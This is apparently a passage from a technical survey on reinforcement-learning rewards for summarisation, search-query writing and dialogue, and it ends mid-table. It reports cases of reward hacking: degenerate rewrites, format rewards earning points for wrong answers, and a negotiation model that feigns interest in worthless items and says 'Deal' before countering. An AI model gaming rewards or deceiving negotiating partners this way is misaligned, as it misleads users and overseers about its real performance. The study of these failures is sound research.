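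The model first undergoes supervised training on paragraphs that a search has selected for their ROUGE scores. Reinforcement learning then uses the average of three ROUGE scores as the reward. The program samples four selections per act and uses RLOO's leave-one-out baseline. Because some languages give higher ROUGE scores than others, it first subtracts the language's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the language's standard deviation. The subtraction cancels when the program compares four selections from the same act, so only the division affects training, by preventing languages with widely varying scores from dominating.

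The gains from this stage were small and uneven.

| Language | ROUGE-1, before and after | ROUGE-2, before and after | ROUGE-L, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.81, 54.96 | 24.64, 24.57 | 36.04, 36.57 |
| French | 58.75, 58.62 | 28.55, 28.67 | 27.23, 28.78 |
| German | 50.31, 50.64 | 23.03, 23.06 | 23.24, 25.14 |
| Bulgarian | 37.44, 37.34 | 17.25, 16.17 | 21.06, 20.26 |

All the results come from a single random seed, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little. The model had already learned from selections with high ROUGE scores during supervised training, so training on the reward had less room to improve it.

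ROUGE is a safer reward here than it was for Paulus and colleagues. The system copies complete paragraphs, so it cannot produce fragments, except possibly where the text is cut at the end. It also stops when the selection reaches the length of the reference summary, so it cannot raise its score by changing the length. This limit would not be available in ordinary use, where an act has no reference summary yet and someone would have to choose the length.

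Rittikar and Ramanna used a judge model only for evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split each reference summary into legal facts and marked each fact as covered, partly covered or missing. It also marked each part of the system's summary as relevant, marginal or irrelevant. Reinforcement learning raised coverage from 44.4% to 45.3% and relevance from 75.3% to 77.2%, but only the gain in relevance was statistically significant. These judgements could have served as a rubric reward, but because they played no part in training, they provide some independent evidence that the higher ROUGE scores came with slightly better selections.

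## Retrieval: rewards for finding documents and answers

A summary is an end product, but a search query only has to retrieve the right documents. A program can therefore score a model's queries by the documents a search engine returns, without judging the wording of the queries.

Policy gradients suit the task of writing search queries well. A search engine takes a string of words and returns a ranked list, and no gradient passes through it, but REINFORCE needs only the value of the reward. Supervised training is harder to set up because people often know which documents are relevant but not which words would retrieve them.

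The words used in a relevant document can be hard to guess. Nogueira (2019), in *Learning Representations and Agents for Information Retrieval*, explains that most search engines begin by looking for documents that share words with the query, so they miss relevant documents that use other terms. On three datasets, BM25, a standard word-matching formula, put a correct document among the first 1,000 results for only 30% to 60% of queries.

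Three scores commonly serve as rewards. Document recall is the share of relevant documents that appear among the first $K$ results. Exact match is 1 if the system's final answer matches a reference answer, ignoring details such as capitalization, and 0 otherwise. Answer F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "Leo Tolstoy" and the system answers "Count Leo Tolstoy", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8, while exact match is 0.

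### Adding words to a query

Nogueira and Cho (2017), in *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to choose the words of a new query. The program first searches with the original query $q_0$. It then collects candidate words from that query and from the documents it found, and the network gives each candidate $t_i$ a probability of selection:

$$P(t_i \mid q_0) = \sigma\left(U^\top \tanh\left(W\,[\phi_a(q_0);\, \phi_b(t_i)] + b\right)\right)$$

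Here $\phi_a$ turns the query into a list of numbers, $\phi_b$ does the same for the candidate and its neighbouring words, and $U$, $W$ and $b$ are learned parameters. $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. During training, the program selects each word at random with its computed probability and searches again with the chosen set $T$. The reward $R$ is the recall among the first 40 results. In ordinary use, the program keeps every word whose probability exceeds a threshold.

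Training minimises

$$C_a = -(R - \bar{R}) \sum_{t \in T} \log P(t \mid q_0)$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the baseline. Suppose the program chose a word with probability 0.2, recall came to 0.5, and the baseline was 0.3. The update pushes the word's logit up by (0.5 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16.

This sum covers only the chosen words. The log-probability of the whole set of coin tosses also includes a term $\log(1 - P)$ for each rejected word. Without those terms, the baseline's effect does not average to zero, and a baseline that is too low raises every word's probability. A second version of the model avoids this problem because it picks one word at a time from the whole pool until it picks a stop marker.

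The baseline comes from a small value network, which predicts recall from the query and the average of the candidate words. The value network minimises $\alpha(R - \bar{R})^2$, where $\alpha$ is a small number such as 0.1. Nogueira and Cho suspected that training was more stable because the small $\alpha$ made the baseline change slowly.

In early experiments the selection probabilities became highly peaked, and the model stopped trying new words that might have worked better. Nogueira and Cho responded with an entropy term, which in a cost to be minimised should read

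$$C_H = \lambda \sum_{t} P(t \mid q_0) \log P(t \mid q_0)$$

with $\lambda$ = 0.001. Their paper prints it with a minus sign, which would discourage variety, but their explanation makes the intention clear.

They tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the query is the titles of a Wikipedia article and one of its sections, such as "Sea Turtle, Diet", and the relevant documents are that section's paragraphs. In the second, the query is a clue from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the only relevant document is the Wikipedia article whose title is the answer. In the third, the query is the title of an academic paper, and the relevant documents are the papers it cites. The table gives recall among the first 40 results, in per cent.

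| Method | Wikipedia sections | *Jeopardy!* | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 43.6 | 23.4 | 12.9 |
| Best expansion without training | 45.1 | 30.5 | 13.2 |
| Supervised, convolutional network | 45.3 | 31.1 | 14.0 |
| REINFORCE, convolutional network | 47.3 | 33.4 | 14.9 |
| REINFORCE, recurrent network | 47.9 | 33.7 | 15.1 |
| Estimated upper bound | 55.9 | 42.4 | 24.6 |

The fairest comparison is between the two convolutional rows, where REINFORCE beat supervised training by 0.9 to 2.3 points. The supervised version learned from labels that marked a word as useful if adding it alone improved recall, so it ignored the effect of combining words. Most of the large gain on *Jeopardy!* came from adding words from the first results, which requires no training.

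To estimate the upper bound, Nogueira and Cho divided the test queries into small groups (for instance, of 100), trained a separate model on each group until its reward stopped rising, and averaged the results. These models could memorise which words worked for each query. The estimate therefore shows that much better queries exist, but not that a model could find them for queries outside its training data. The true bound may be higher, because even these models may have missed the best words.

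The choice of words depended on the reward. For the query "Northwestern Connecticut Community College", the model trained on *Jeopardy!* added proper names such as "Tunxis", which might be answers, while the one trained on citations added varied topics such as "library" and "arts center". The models also picked words like "the", since recall doesn't penalise useless words. Queries averaged 47 words with the coin-toss version and 15 with the one-at-a-time version, which had slightly lower recall.

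### Rewriting questions for another system

In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained a model to rewrite whole questions and scored the answers instead of the documents. The model sends each rewritten question to BiDAF, a fixed neural network that picks an answer out of search-result snippets. The reward is the F1 score of BiDAF's answer against the correct answer to the original question.

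The rewriter began as a translation model, trained on United Nations documents in six languages and then on pairs of English paraphrases. Training continued with REINFORCE, using the average reward for the question as the baseline and adding an entropy bonus. After training, the system sent 20 rewrites of each *Jeopardy!* clue to BiDAF, and a separate network selected one of the answers.

| Questions sent to BiDAF | Answer F1 |
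|---|---|
| Original clue | 34.6 |
| One rewrite, before reinforcement learning | 31.0 |
| One rewrite, after reinforcement learning | 36.8 |
| 20 rewrites with selection, before reinforcement learning | 42.9 |
| 20 rewrites with selection, after reinforcement learning | 45.6 |

The full system gained 11 points over the original clues, but asking 20 times and selecting an answer gained about 8 without any reinforcement learning.

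Buck and colleagues also report that training could settle on a degenerate policy in which the rewriter sent the same meaningless question for every clue. This policy still earned a fair reward because BiDAF could often guess a likely answer from the snippets alone. The entropy bonus usually prevented this outcome, but too large a bonus could make the rewrites random.

Even the successful rewriter produced strange English. One clue asks which count, the author of *War and Peace*, influenced Gandhi. Before reinforcement learning, the model rewrote it as "Who influenced count wrote war?" Afterwards it wrote "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" A follow-up study, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018), found that 99.8% of the rewrites began with "What is name". Their average length had grown from 6.3 to 11.9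 words, and they repeated words more often. Some contained invented forms, such as "densey" for "dense".

Much of this was useful. Repeating a word gives it more weight, and changing its ending can make it match the snippets. Both are old techniques in information retrieval. BiDAF processes words letter by letter, so it could make use of even "densey". The reward didn't measure fluency, and the questions only had to work for BiDAF. The answers did improve, so "reward hacking" would be a harsh description. But the model had learned how to query one particular network, and it became worse at paraphrasing ordinary English. On image captions, its BLEU score against human paraphrases fell from 11.4 before reinforcement learning to 8.6 after.

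### Attempts at fluent rewrites

Odd wording matters more when a customer has to read the rewritten question. In *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Chen, Yu and Wang tried several changes to Buck and colleagues' system, including a critic, a greedy-output baseline, a penalty for repeated words and a fluency bonus. None clearly beat the original method on reward, and most of the resulting models produced rewrites close to the 50-token limit.

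The fluency bonus was $1/(1+H)$, where $H$ is the average negative log-probability of the rewrite's tokens. These probabilities apparently came from the rewriter itself. If so, the bonus measured the model's confidence, and the model could raise it by confidently repeating itself. Probabilities from a frozen reference model, as in a KL penalty, would have been harder to raise this way.

A better starting point helped more. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a larger pretrained model, to turn badly written questions into good ones, and then applied REINFORCE. T5 learned almost three times as fast as the older rewriter and reached an F1 of about 0.37, compared with the older model's 0.38. Its rewrites also got higher fluency scores from a separate model trained on human ratings. Reinforcement learning still made both models' rewrites less fluent, and when training went on too long, T5 also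 began to repeat words and its score on new questions fell.

Fluency did not guarantee accuracy either. Before reinforcement learning, T5 turned a clue about a Nobel laureate who failed the entrance exams in Bologna into a fluent question about how to prove this, and placed the university in "Bosnia and Herzegovina, Italy". After reinforcement learning, its question was less fluent but kept the clue's meaning: "What 1909 nobel prize winner failed entrance exams univ bologna, italy?"

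### Several rewriters instead of one

Asking 20 times helps, so it may be worth training for variety directly. In *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation*, Nogueira, Bulian and Ciaramita (2018) divided the training queries at random into ten parts and trained a separate rewriter on each. Another network, the aggregator, then combined and ranked the results. The table gives mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the list.

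| System | Wikipedia sections | *Jeopardy!* | Citations | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rewriter | 12.8 | 15.9 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Ten rewriters, all the data each | 14.1 | 29.3 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Ten rewriters, a tenth of the data each | 14.3 | 30.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Ten rewriters, all the data each, longer training | 14.8 | 31.2 | 5.6 | 10 |

The first row has no aggregator, which accounts for part of the difference. On the *Jeopardy!* validation data, one rewriter scored 15.0 alone and 21.5 when it supplied 20 sampled queries to an aggregator. Ten rewriters with an aggregator scored 29.7, so most of the gain came from having different rewriters. Rewriters trained on all the data for ten times as long did slightly better, so dividing the data mainly saved computation.

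The rewriters helped much less when the downstream system was stronger. When Nogueira and colleagues replaced the aggregator with BERT, a large pretrained language model, the *Jeopardy!* score rose to 42.5, but a classical query expansion method reached 41.3 with the same ranker. On question answering, BERT scored an F1 of 69.1 with or without the rewriters, which had raised BiDAF's score from 34.6 to 49.0.

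### Searching while reasoning

Current systems use one language model to write queries, read the results and answer the question. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a typical example, the model reasons in text and writes a query between two search tags. The program pauses generation, runs the search and inserts the passages it finds, and the model continues from the longer text. This repeats until the model writes an answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions. A second query can therefore use a name found by the first.

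Search-R1 uses PPO or GRPO to train a model on complete runs, and the only reward is exact match on the final answer. Good queries, relevant passages and correct formatting earn no reward. Jin and colleagues report that this training improved performance on seven question-answering datasets over other ways of using retrieval, by 41% for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and 20% for a three-billion-parameter one.

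Related systems followed the same pattern in 2025. *ReSearch* (2025) trained models with GRPO, without human examples of reasoning with searches. *All-in-One Memory* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepRetrieval and Search-R1 among methods that learn search strategies to improve later answers.

A run mixes text by the model with text from the search engine, and only the first kind should affect the gradient. The probability of the whole run is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probabilities of the search results given the queries. The search results don't depend on the model's parameters, so they disappear when the program differentiates the logarithm. For one run with baseline $b$, this leaves

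$$(R - b) \sum_{t} I_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $I_t$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for retrieved ones. The model still reads the passages, because they remain in $y_{<t}$ when it predicts its own next token.

Without this mask, training would make the model more likely to recite the retrieved passages after a success and less likely to after a failure. If the model wrote 200 tokens and the passages contained 1,000, five-sixths of the terms in the sum would come from text the model didn't write. Search-R1 also leaves retrieved tokens out of the KL penalty. *R1-Searcher* (2025) likewise masks the documents because the model is not supposed to generate them. In *R-Search* (2025), the model also writes notes in its own words on the evidence it has found. The program masks the documents but trains on these notes, since the model wrote them.

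### Comparing reward shapes

Exact match is simple, but small models rarely achieve it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, from September 2026, tested three rewards on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 0.8-billion-parameter model: exact match, answer F1, and F1 with a floor, which gave 0.1 to a wrong answer in the correct format. The researchers trained with GRPO on questions that require two to four linked facts, using three random seeds per reward, and tested on seven benchmarks.

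The table shows the average exact-match score of the best checkpoint in the first 180 steps. The untrained model scored 0.092.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

Training on exact match gave the worst exact-match score with all three seeds. If the rewards were equally good, the probability of this would be 1 in 27. The evidence is still fairly thin. The researchers chose each checkpoint using the same questions they report scores on, which inflates the scores, and only the gap for seed 44 is clearly larger than this inflation. In that seed's exact-match run, the score also recovered to 0.318 by step 310, so the gap may partly reflect slower early learning.

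A likely cause is that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. At the start of training, about 4.7% of answers were exact matches. With five runs per question, at least 79% of groups would then have identical rewards, nearly always all zeros. F1 gives a nearly correct answer a higher reward than a useless one. The researchers did not record the spread of rewards within groups, so they could not confirm this cause. Larger groups might have helped as much as a different reward.

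The F1 rewards also led to fewer searches. In the longest run, with F1 alone, the model went from 6.6 searches per question to 3.4 and from 6,435 tokens to 3,694, while its reward rose. F1 with the floor had a similar effect. With exact match, the model still made 6.2 searches at the end. None of the rewards included a term for length, but an attempt that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens usually had no answer and so received no reward. F1 gave a partly correct answer more reward than an attempt that ran out of tokens, while exact match usually gave both 0.

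In seven of the nine runs, the checkpoints that searched more were more accurate, so searching less did not in itself improve the answers. The exact-match models' main weakness was failing to finish. On questions requiring several facts, they failed to finish 22.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor.

The best reward may differ for larger models. The paper cites one study at seven billion parameters in which F1 did better than exact match, and another at three billion and above in which plain F1 did worse because the model stopped giving final answers. In the second study, F1 with an added penalty on actions did better than exact match. The small model never stopped giving final answers under plain F1, and nobody yet knows how to predict when this problem will appear.

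### Higher reward without better research

Rewards for format are easy to exploit. With seed 44, the floor of 0.1 produced the highest peak training reward, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%. Training with plain F1 as the reward produced peaks of 0.314 and 21.9%. The extra reward under the floor came from well-formed wrong answers.

*QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical search agent trained with a reward that added a small format score to every answer. The format score rose steadily, while correctness fluctuated without improving. When only correct answers earned the format score, both scores rose together.

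Scores for intermediate steps can mislead in the same way. *MemRetriever* (2026) trained a system for searching long-term memory, and first rewarded its notes for resembling the reference evidence in wording and meaning. The paper reports that this reward kept rising while the final answers did not improve. The revised reward gave credit only for evidence that covered the facts needed for the answer, and added a bonus for deleting redundant notes without losing any of those facts.

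A reward for correct answers is the same whether the model found the answer through research, guessed it or already knew it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of science benchmarks, conjectures that training on final answers encourages guessing, because a guess is sometimes rewarded and giving up never is. The study does not test this with a training experiment. In an older example, the rewriter that sent BiDAF the same meaningless question for every clue earned reward without using the clue.

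One remedy is to train on questions that guessing cannot solve. In *Dr. Free* (2026), one model writes training questions for a search agent, and its reward for a simple question is

$$g = \ell(A \mid q, c) - \ell(A \mid q, \varnothing)$$

where $\ell$ measures how likely a model finds the correct answer $A$, with the retrieved evidence $c$ in the first term and with no evidence in the second. If these values are −0.5 and −3, the question earns 2.5. If the model already knows the answer and the second value is −0.6, it earns only 0.1. For questions with several steps, the program subtracts the score of the best available shortcut.

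Needless searches are harder to attribute to the reward. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) offers a proof that rewarding only the final answer makes harmful steps in successful runs more likely. The proof applies to a single update on a successful run. Over many samples, REINFORCE with a baseline makes a step less likely if it lowers the chance of success. However, nothing in the reward discourages a search that neither helps nor harms. In the small-agent experiments, completed runs were most accurate with two searches under all three rewards, yet the exact-match model averaged about six during training. Some of those extra searches were probably wasted, although harder questions may need more searches.

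A reward can also improve answers while the citations supporting them get worse. In *SciLENS*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of O-Researcher, a 72-billion-parameter research agent. On SciFact, a benchmark for checking scientific claims, the version trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the supervised version for correctness (74.2 against 48.6) but lower for citation accuracy (25.0 against 40.8). On the other three benchmarks with citation scores, the reinforcement-learning version was better on both measures, so these results don't suggest that this usually happens.

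### Rewarding the evidence

One remedy is to reward evidence as well as answers. Zheng and colleagues did this for their own agent, which searches a local collection of 12 million academic records. A judge model wrote a rubric for each training question, with criteria for the answer, the plan and whether evidence supported the claims. They then retrained the agent several times, leaving out a different part of the reward each time. The table shows correctness on the four established benchmarks.

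| Reward | QASA | SciFact | PubMedQA | ScholarQA-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.6 | 88.9 | 77.5 | 74.0 |
| Without evidence criteria | 46.5 | 86.2 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Without answer reward | 41.2 | 72.5 | 64.3 | 62.1 |

Removing the evidence criteria lowered scores by 1 to 3 points, about as much as they varied between evaluation runs, while removing the answer reward lowered them by 6 to 16. Training the agent on the complete reward raised citation accuracy by 2 to 5 points over the supervised version. Zheng and colleagues did not report citation accuracy without the evidence criteria, so it is unclear how much those criteria contributed to the gain.

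*All-in-One Memory* describes a system that scores every step an agent takes as it searches a long history, such as months of conversation. After each search, the agent decides whether to save a note, skip the results or stop. A reward model first learns from rules that give credit for needed evidence the agent has not yet found, and then from the judgements of a stronger reasoning model. The system averages the scores for each type of action before combining them, so the agent can't collect more reward by searching more often. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, the system had an F1 of 61.0, compared with 58.7 for the best earlier method. Wang and colleagues also changed how the system stores its history, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

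*Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) uses a simpler reward, mainly the amount of new evidence that each search recovers. Training with this reward helped, but the paper leaves comparisons with plain evidence recall and with rewards that include the final answer for future work. Evidence recall is close to the reward that Nogueira and Cho used in 2017, and both have the practical drawback that someone must label the relevant evidence for every training question.

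## Dialogue: rewards for lively talk, good deals and user approval

A search engine returns the same documents whenever it gets the same query, but people respond to the same message in different ways. In dialogue, the reward depends on those responses. If the model writes the words $y$ and a partner $\rho$ writes the words $u$, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta,\ u \sim \rho}\left[R(y, u)\right]$$

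The gradient excludes the partner's words, as it does retrieved passages. But the partner determines which messages earn a reward, so a model trained with one partner may do badly with another. Training takes thousands of conversations, and people are slow and expensive, so researchers have mostly used a program as the partner.

Dialogue also has no single reference answer. "How old are you?" has many good replies, and most share no words with the one in a transcript. Researchers have therefore based rewards on their own definitions of a good conversation, points in a game, or users' reactions.

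### Two copies of a chatbot in conversation

Chatbots trained by maximum likelihood on film subtitles answered many different messages with "I don't know", which is common in the data and fits almost anywhere. Two such chatbots could also get stuck repeating "See you later" to each other. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) addressed both faults with a reward that combined three scores for each reply $a$.

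The score for ease of answering uses a list $S$ of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea". It is high if a frozen supervised model $p$ gives these responses a low probability of coming next:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{N_s} \log p(s \mid a)$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of tokens in $s$. The score for new information compares the reply with the same speaker's previous turn. The network turns each into a list of numbers, $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{old}}$, and the score falls as the two become more similar:

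$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})$$

The coherence score checks that the reply fits the two preceding turns $c$. It also uses a model trained in reverse, which predicts the partner's last turn $q$ from the reply:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a} \log p(a \mid c) + \frac{1}{N_q} \log p_{\text{reverse}}(q \mid a)$$

"I don't know" scores poorly on the reverse part because it reveals little about what came before. The total reward is $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$.

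The value of $r_2$ is 0.11 for a near-repetition with a cosine of 0.9 and 1.20 for a turn with a cosine of 0.3. An abrupt change of subject would therefore score highly on new information, and the coherence score has to counteract this. The first part of the coherence score favours text to which the frozen model assigns high probability, much as a KL penalty does.

Li and colleagues started with supervised training on about 80 million pairs of messages and replies from subtitles. They then used REINFORCE with the coherence score alone to produce what they call the mutual information model. Finally, they had two copies of that model exchange messages, for two turns at first and later for up to five. They weighted every reply by the total reward of the conversation, so its weight also depended on the replies that came after it.

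The table shows how long simulated conversations lasted on 1,000 test messages, and how varied the models' replies were.

| Model | Average turns | Distinct words per word written | Distinct word pairs per word written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 |
| Mutual information | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| Full reward | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 |

The figures for length are weak evidence of better conversation. A conversation counted as over when a speaker used one of eight dull phrases or repeated more than 80% of the words from its previous turn. The reward discouraged nearly the same behavior, so longer conversations mainly show that training reduced what the reward penalized.

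Human judgements are more informative. Three judges compared the full model with the mutual information model on each item. The figures are percentages.

| What the judges compared | Full reward better | Mutual information better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of one reply | 40 | 36 | 24 |
| Ease of answering one reply | 52 | 23 | 25 |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72 | 12 | 16 |

The reward improved whole conversations much more than single replies. The full model often ended a turn with a question. When asked its age, for example, it answered "I'm 16", as the mutual information model did, but added "why are you asking?" Its BLEU score was lower than the mutual information model's (1.28 against 1.44), so measuring overlap with a reference would not have shown the improvement. However, the judges only read conversations between two copies of a program, and nobody tested whether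 people would enjoy talking to it.

The hand-written reward also had gaps. In one simulation, the two copies asked for each other's name and age in an endless loop. Each turn differed from the speaker's previous one, so the score for new information did not detect the repetition. The model also sometimes switched to a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that rewards from people would be better.

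A later system shows how strongly the outcome depends on the mixture. In *Learning as Conversation*, Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to teach people the content of a short passage. During training it talked to a frozen "student" model that had not seen the passage. One reward, for coverage, was the increase in ROUGE-1 overlap between the passage and the conversation. Another, for coherence, was a classifier's estimate of whether the reply fitted the conversation. They used self-critical training and mixed in a supervised loss to keep the text fluent.

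They then had 24 people talk to the chatbots. Afterwards, the participants tried to fill in names and other details missing from sentences in the passage, using only the conversation. The table gives the results for news passages.

| Reward | Details filled in (%) | Coherence, classifier (0–1) | Coherence, people (1–3) | Overall quality, people (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 | 0.52 | 2.28 | 1.87 |
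| Coverage | 58.6 | 0.25 | 2.14 | 2.37 |
| Coherence | 40.2 | 0.85 | 2.40 | 1.93 |
| Both | 52.5 | 0.60 | 2.57 | 2.53 |

With the coverage reward alone, the chatbot copied from the passage and ignored the question. When a user asked what Concorde was famous for, it answered that the plane first flew in 1969. With the coherence reward alone, it answered that Concorde was "famous for the speed of sound at Mach 2.04", which addresses the question but garbles the fact. The classifier gave this version its highest score, but people found the version with both rewards more coherent. That version also had the best overall rating on Wikipedia passages and paper abstracts.

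### Bargaining for points

A negotiation has a clear score, which can serve as the reward without anyone having to define good conversation. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 negotiations between paid crowd workers. Each pair had to divide a set of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, totaling 10 points for the whole set. The two exchanged messages and then separately entered the deal they thought they had made. If they failed to agree or their entries conflicted, both got zero.

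A model trained to imitate these negotiations wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues therefore let one copy practise against a frozen copy and trained it with REINFORCE. Each token that the learner wrote at position $t$ received the weight

$$R_t = \gamma^{T-t}\,(r - \mu)$$

where $r$ is the learner's points, $\mu$ is a running average of past points, $T$ is the length of the dialogue and $\gamma$ is 0.95. A token 20 places before the end thus has about 36% of the weight of the last token. After every four of these updates, the program made one supervised update on human dialogues.

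They also tested a planning method called rollouts, which needs no further training. Before sending each message, the program samples ten candidates, simulates five continuations of the negotiation for each, and sends the one with the best average result.

The table gives average points for the model and its opponent, counting failed negotiations as zero. The people believed they were negotiating with other people.

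| Model | Points against frozen model | Deals (%) | Points against people | Deals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5 |
| REINFORCE | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3 |
| Supervised with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1 |
| REINFORCE with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2 |

In Lewis and colleagues' negotiations with people, REINFORCE lowered the model's average score from 4.7 to 4.3 points, or from 5.2 to 4.6 with rollouts, when failed negotiations were included. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, it raised the average from 6.2 to 6.4, or from 7.1 to 8.0 with rollouts. The paper's statement that the reinforcement-learning agents outperformed the supervised ones against people is true only of negotiations that ended in a deal.

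The frozen partner explains much of this. If the learner kept rephrasing the same demand, the partner tended to give in, while people often preferred to leave with nothing. The trained model with rollouts also sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counteroffer. In the human data, messages with these openings usually came at the end of a negotiation, so the frozen partner rarely objected, but real people found the tactic frustrating.

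Lewis and colleagues also report that their models learned to deceive. In one negotiation, only the two hats had any value for the model, at 5 points each. It began by asking for everything except the ball, including four worthless books. When the person refused, it gave up the books as an apparent concession and got both hats, for the full 10 points. The crowd workers had generally been honest, but the reward counted only points, so nothing in it discouraged a false show of interest. Lewis and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The example comes from the version with rollouts, so planning may have contributed as much as training. Bargainers also commonly open by demanding nearly everything, and that demand would look the same whether or not the model planned to concede.

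### Language drift and the "secret language"

Because points don't depend on good English, two copies of a model that learn together can adapt to each other's odd wording, as long as the messages work between them. Lewis and colleagues found that updating both copies made their text diverge from human language, so they froze one. This divergence is called language drift.

The strange messages became famous in the summer of 2017. According to Fortune (2026), a bot would write something like "i i can i i i everything else" to mean that it would take three items and leave the rest. Newspapers falsely reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm after they invented their own language. The researchers had changed the training because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and the research continued. The bots were part of a research project and had never been released to Facebook's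 users, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017). Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that they had not included a reward for speaking as a normal person would (WTOP, *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart*, 2017).

Freezing the partner and adding supervised updates reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. In Lewis and colleagues' tests, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. They note that some of this increase may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

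### Choosing a dialogue act instead of words

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, kept reinforcement learning away from the wording altogether. Their model first chooses a code $z$ for the whole reply, given the conversation $c$, and a second part of the network, the decoder, turns the code into words. The code consists of ten symbols with 20 possible values each, so there are about $10^{13}$ codes. Nobody labels them. Supervised training gives them meanings that help to predict human replies, such as asking what the partner wants. REINFORCE then changes only how the model chooses codes:

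$$\sum_{t} R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_t \mid c_t)$$

Here $t$ counts turns instead of words, and the decoder stays frozen. The method also divides the reward among a few choices per conversation, rather than the hundreds that word-by-word training may involve.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches on Lewis and colleagues' negotiation task, using a simulated partner. Each cell gives the values before and after reinforcement learning.

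| What REINFORCE trains | Points | Perplexity | Distinct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 3.75, 7.61 | 5.23, 8.23 | 109, 5 |
| Codes | 2.65, 7.27 | 5.35, 6.14 | 58, 202 |

The word-level model won slightly more points but used only five different replies across all test scenarios. It insisted on the hats and balls until the simulated partner gave in. This happened even though Zhao and colleagues added a supervised update after every four reinforcement-learning updates, as Lewis and colleagues had done. The model that chose codes asked about preferences, made different offers and held out for the most valuable items.

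A second task used recorded conversations with a travel and booking assistant. The reward depended on whether the model's replies supplied everything the user had asked for. The success rate rose from 61% to 79% for the model trained with words, and from 57% to 79% for the one trained with codes. But the word-level model did this by stringing together train numbers, days and places. Its BLEU score fell from 18.9 to 1.4, and its perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11. Occasional supervised updates improved its wording but limited its reward.

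Choosing codes does not fully prevent drift. On the travel task, the code-based model's BLEU score also fell, from 19.1 to 12.8. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the codes with continuous numbers, training was unstable and often failed. They suspect that the model produced values the frozen decoder had not been trained on. Neither task involved live people, so these results show better wording by automatic measures but do not show greater success with users.

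### A partner who can walk away

Freezing the decoder protects the model's wording, but the model can still learn a bad strategy from its simulated partner. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that Lewis and colleagues' partner was too agreeable because about 80% of the human negotiations it imitated ended in a deal. In one example, the partner accepted an offer worth nothing to it. A model trained against such a partner can get good deals without learning to compromise.

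They tried two remedies. One was a fairer reward, borrowed from economics. It subtracts a charge for any gap between the two scores, with a weight of $a$ if the partner is ahead and $b$ if the model is ahead. If the model gets $m$ points and its partner gets $n$, the reward is

$$U = m - a\,(n - m) \ \text{ if } n \ge m, \qquad U = m - b\,(m - n) \ \text{ if } n < m$$

A selfish agent has $a = b = 0$, and a fair one has $a = b = 0.75$. A deal of 8 points to 0 is worth 8 to the selfish agent but only 2 to the fair one, which would do better with a deal of 6 to 6.

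The other remedy was to train against a tougher partner. Chawla and colleagues first trained a selfish agent and a fair agent against the usual supervised partner, then used these two as partners for training new agents. A negotiation that reached 20 messages without a deal counted as a failure and earned no reward. About 100 people then negotiated with each of the six resulting agents.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal (%) |
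|---|---|---|---|---|
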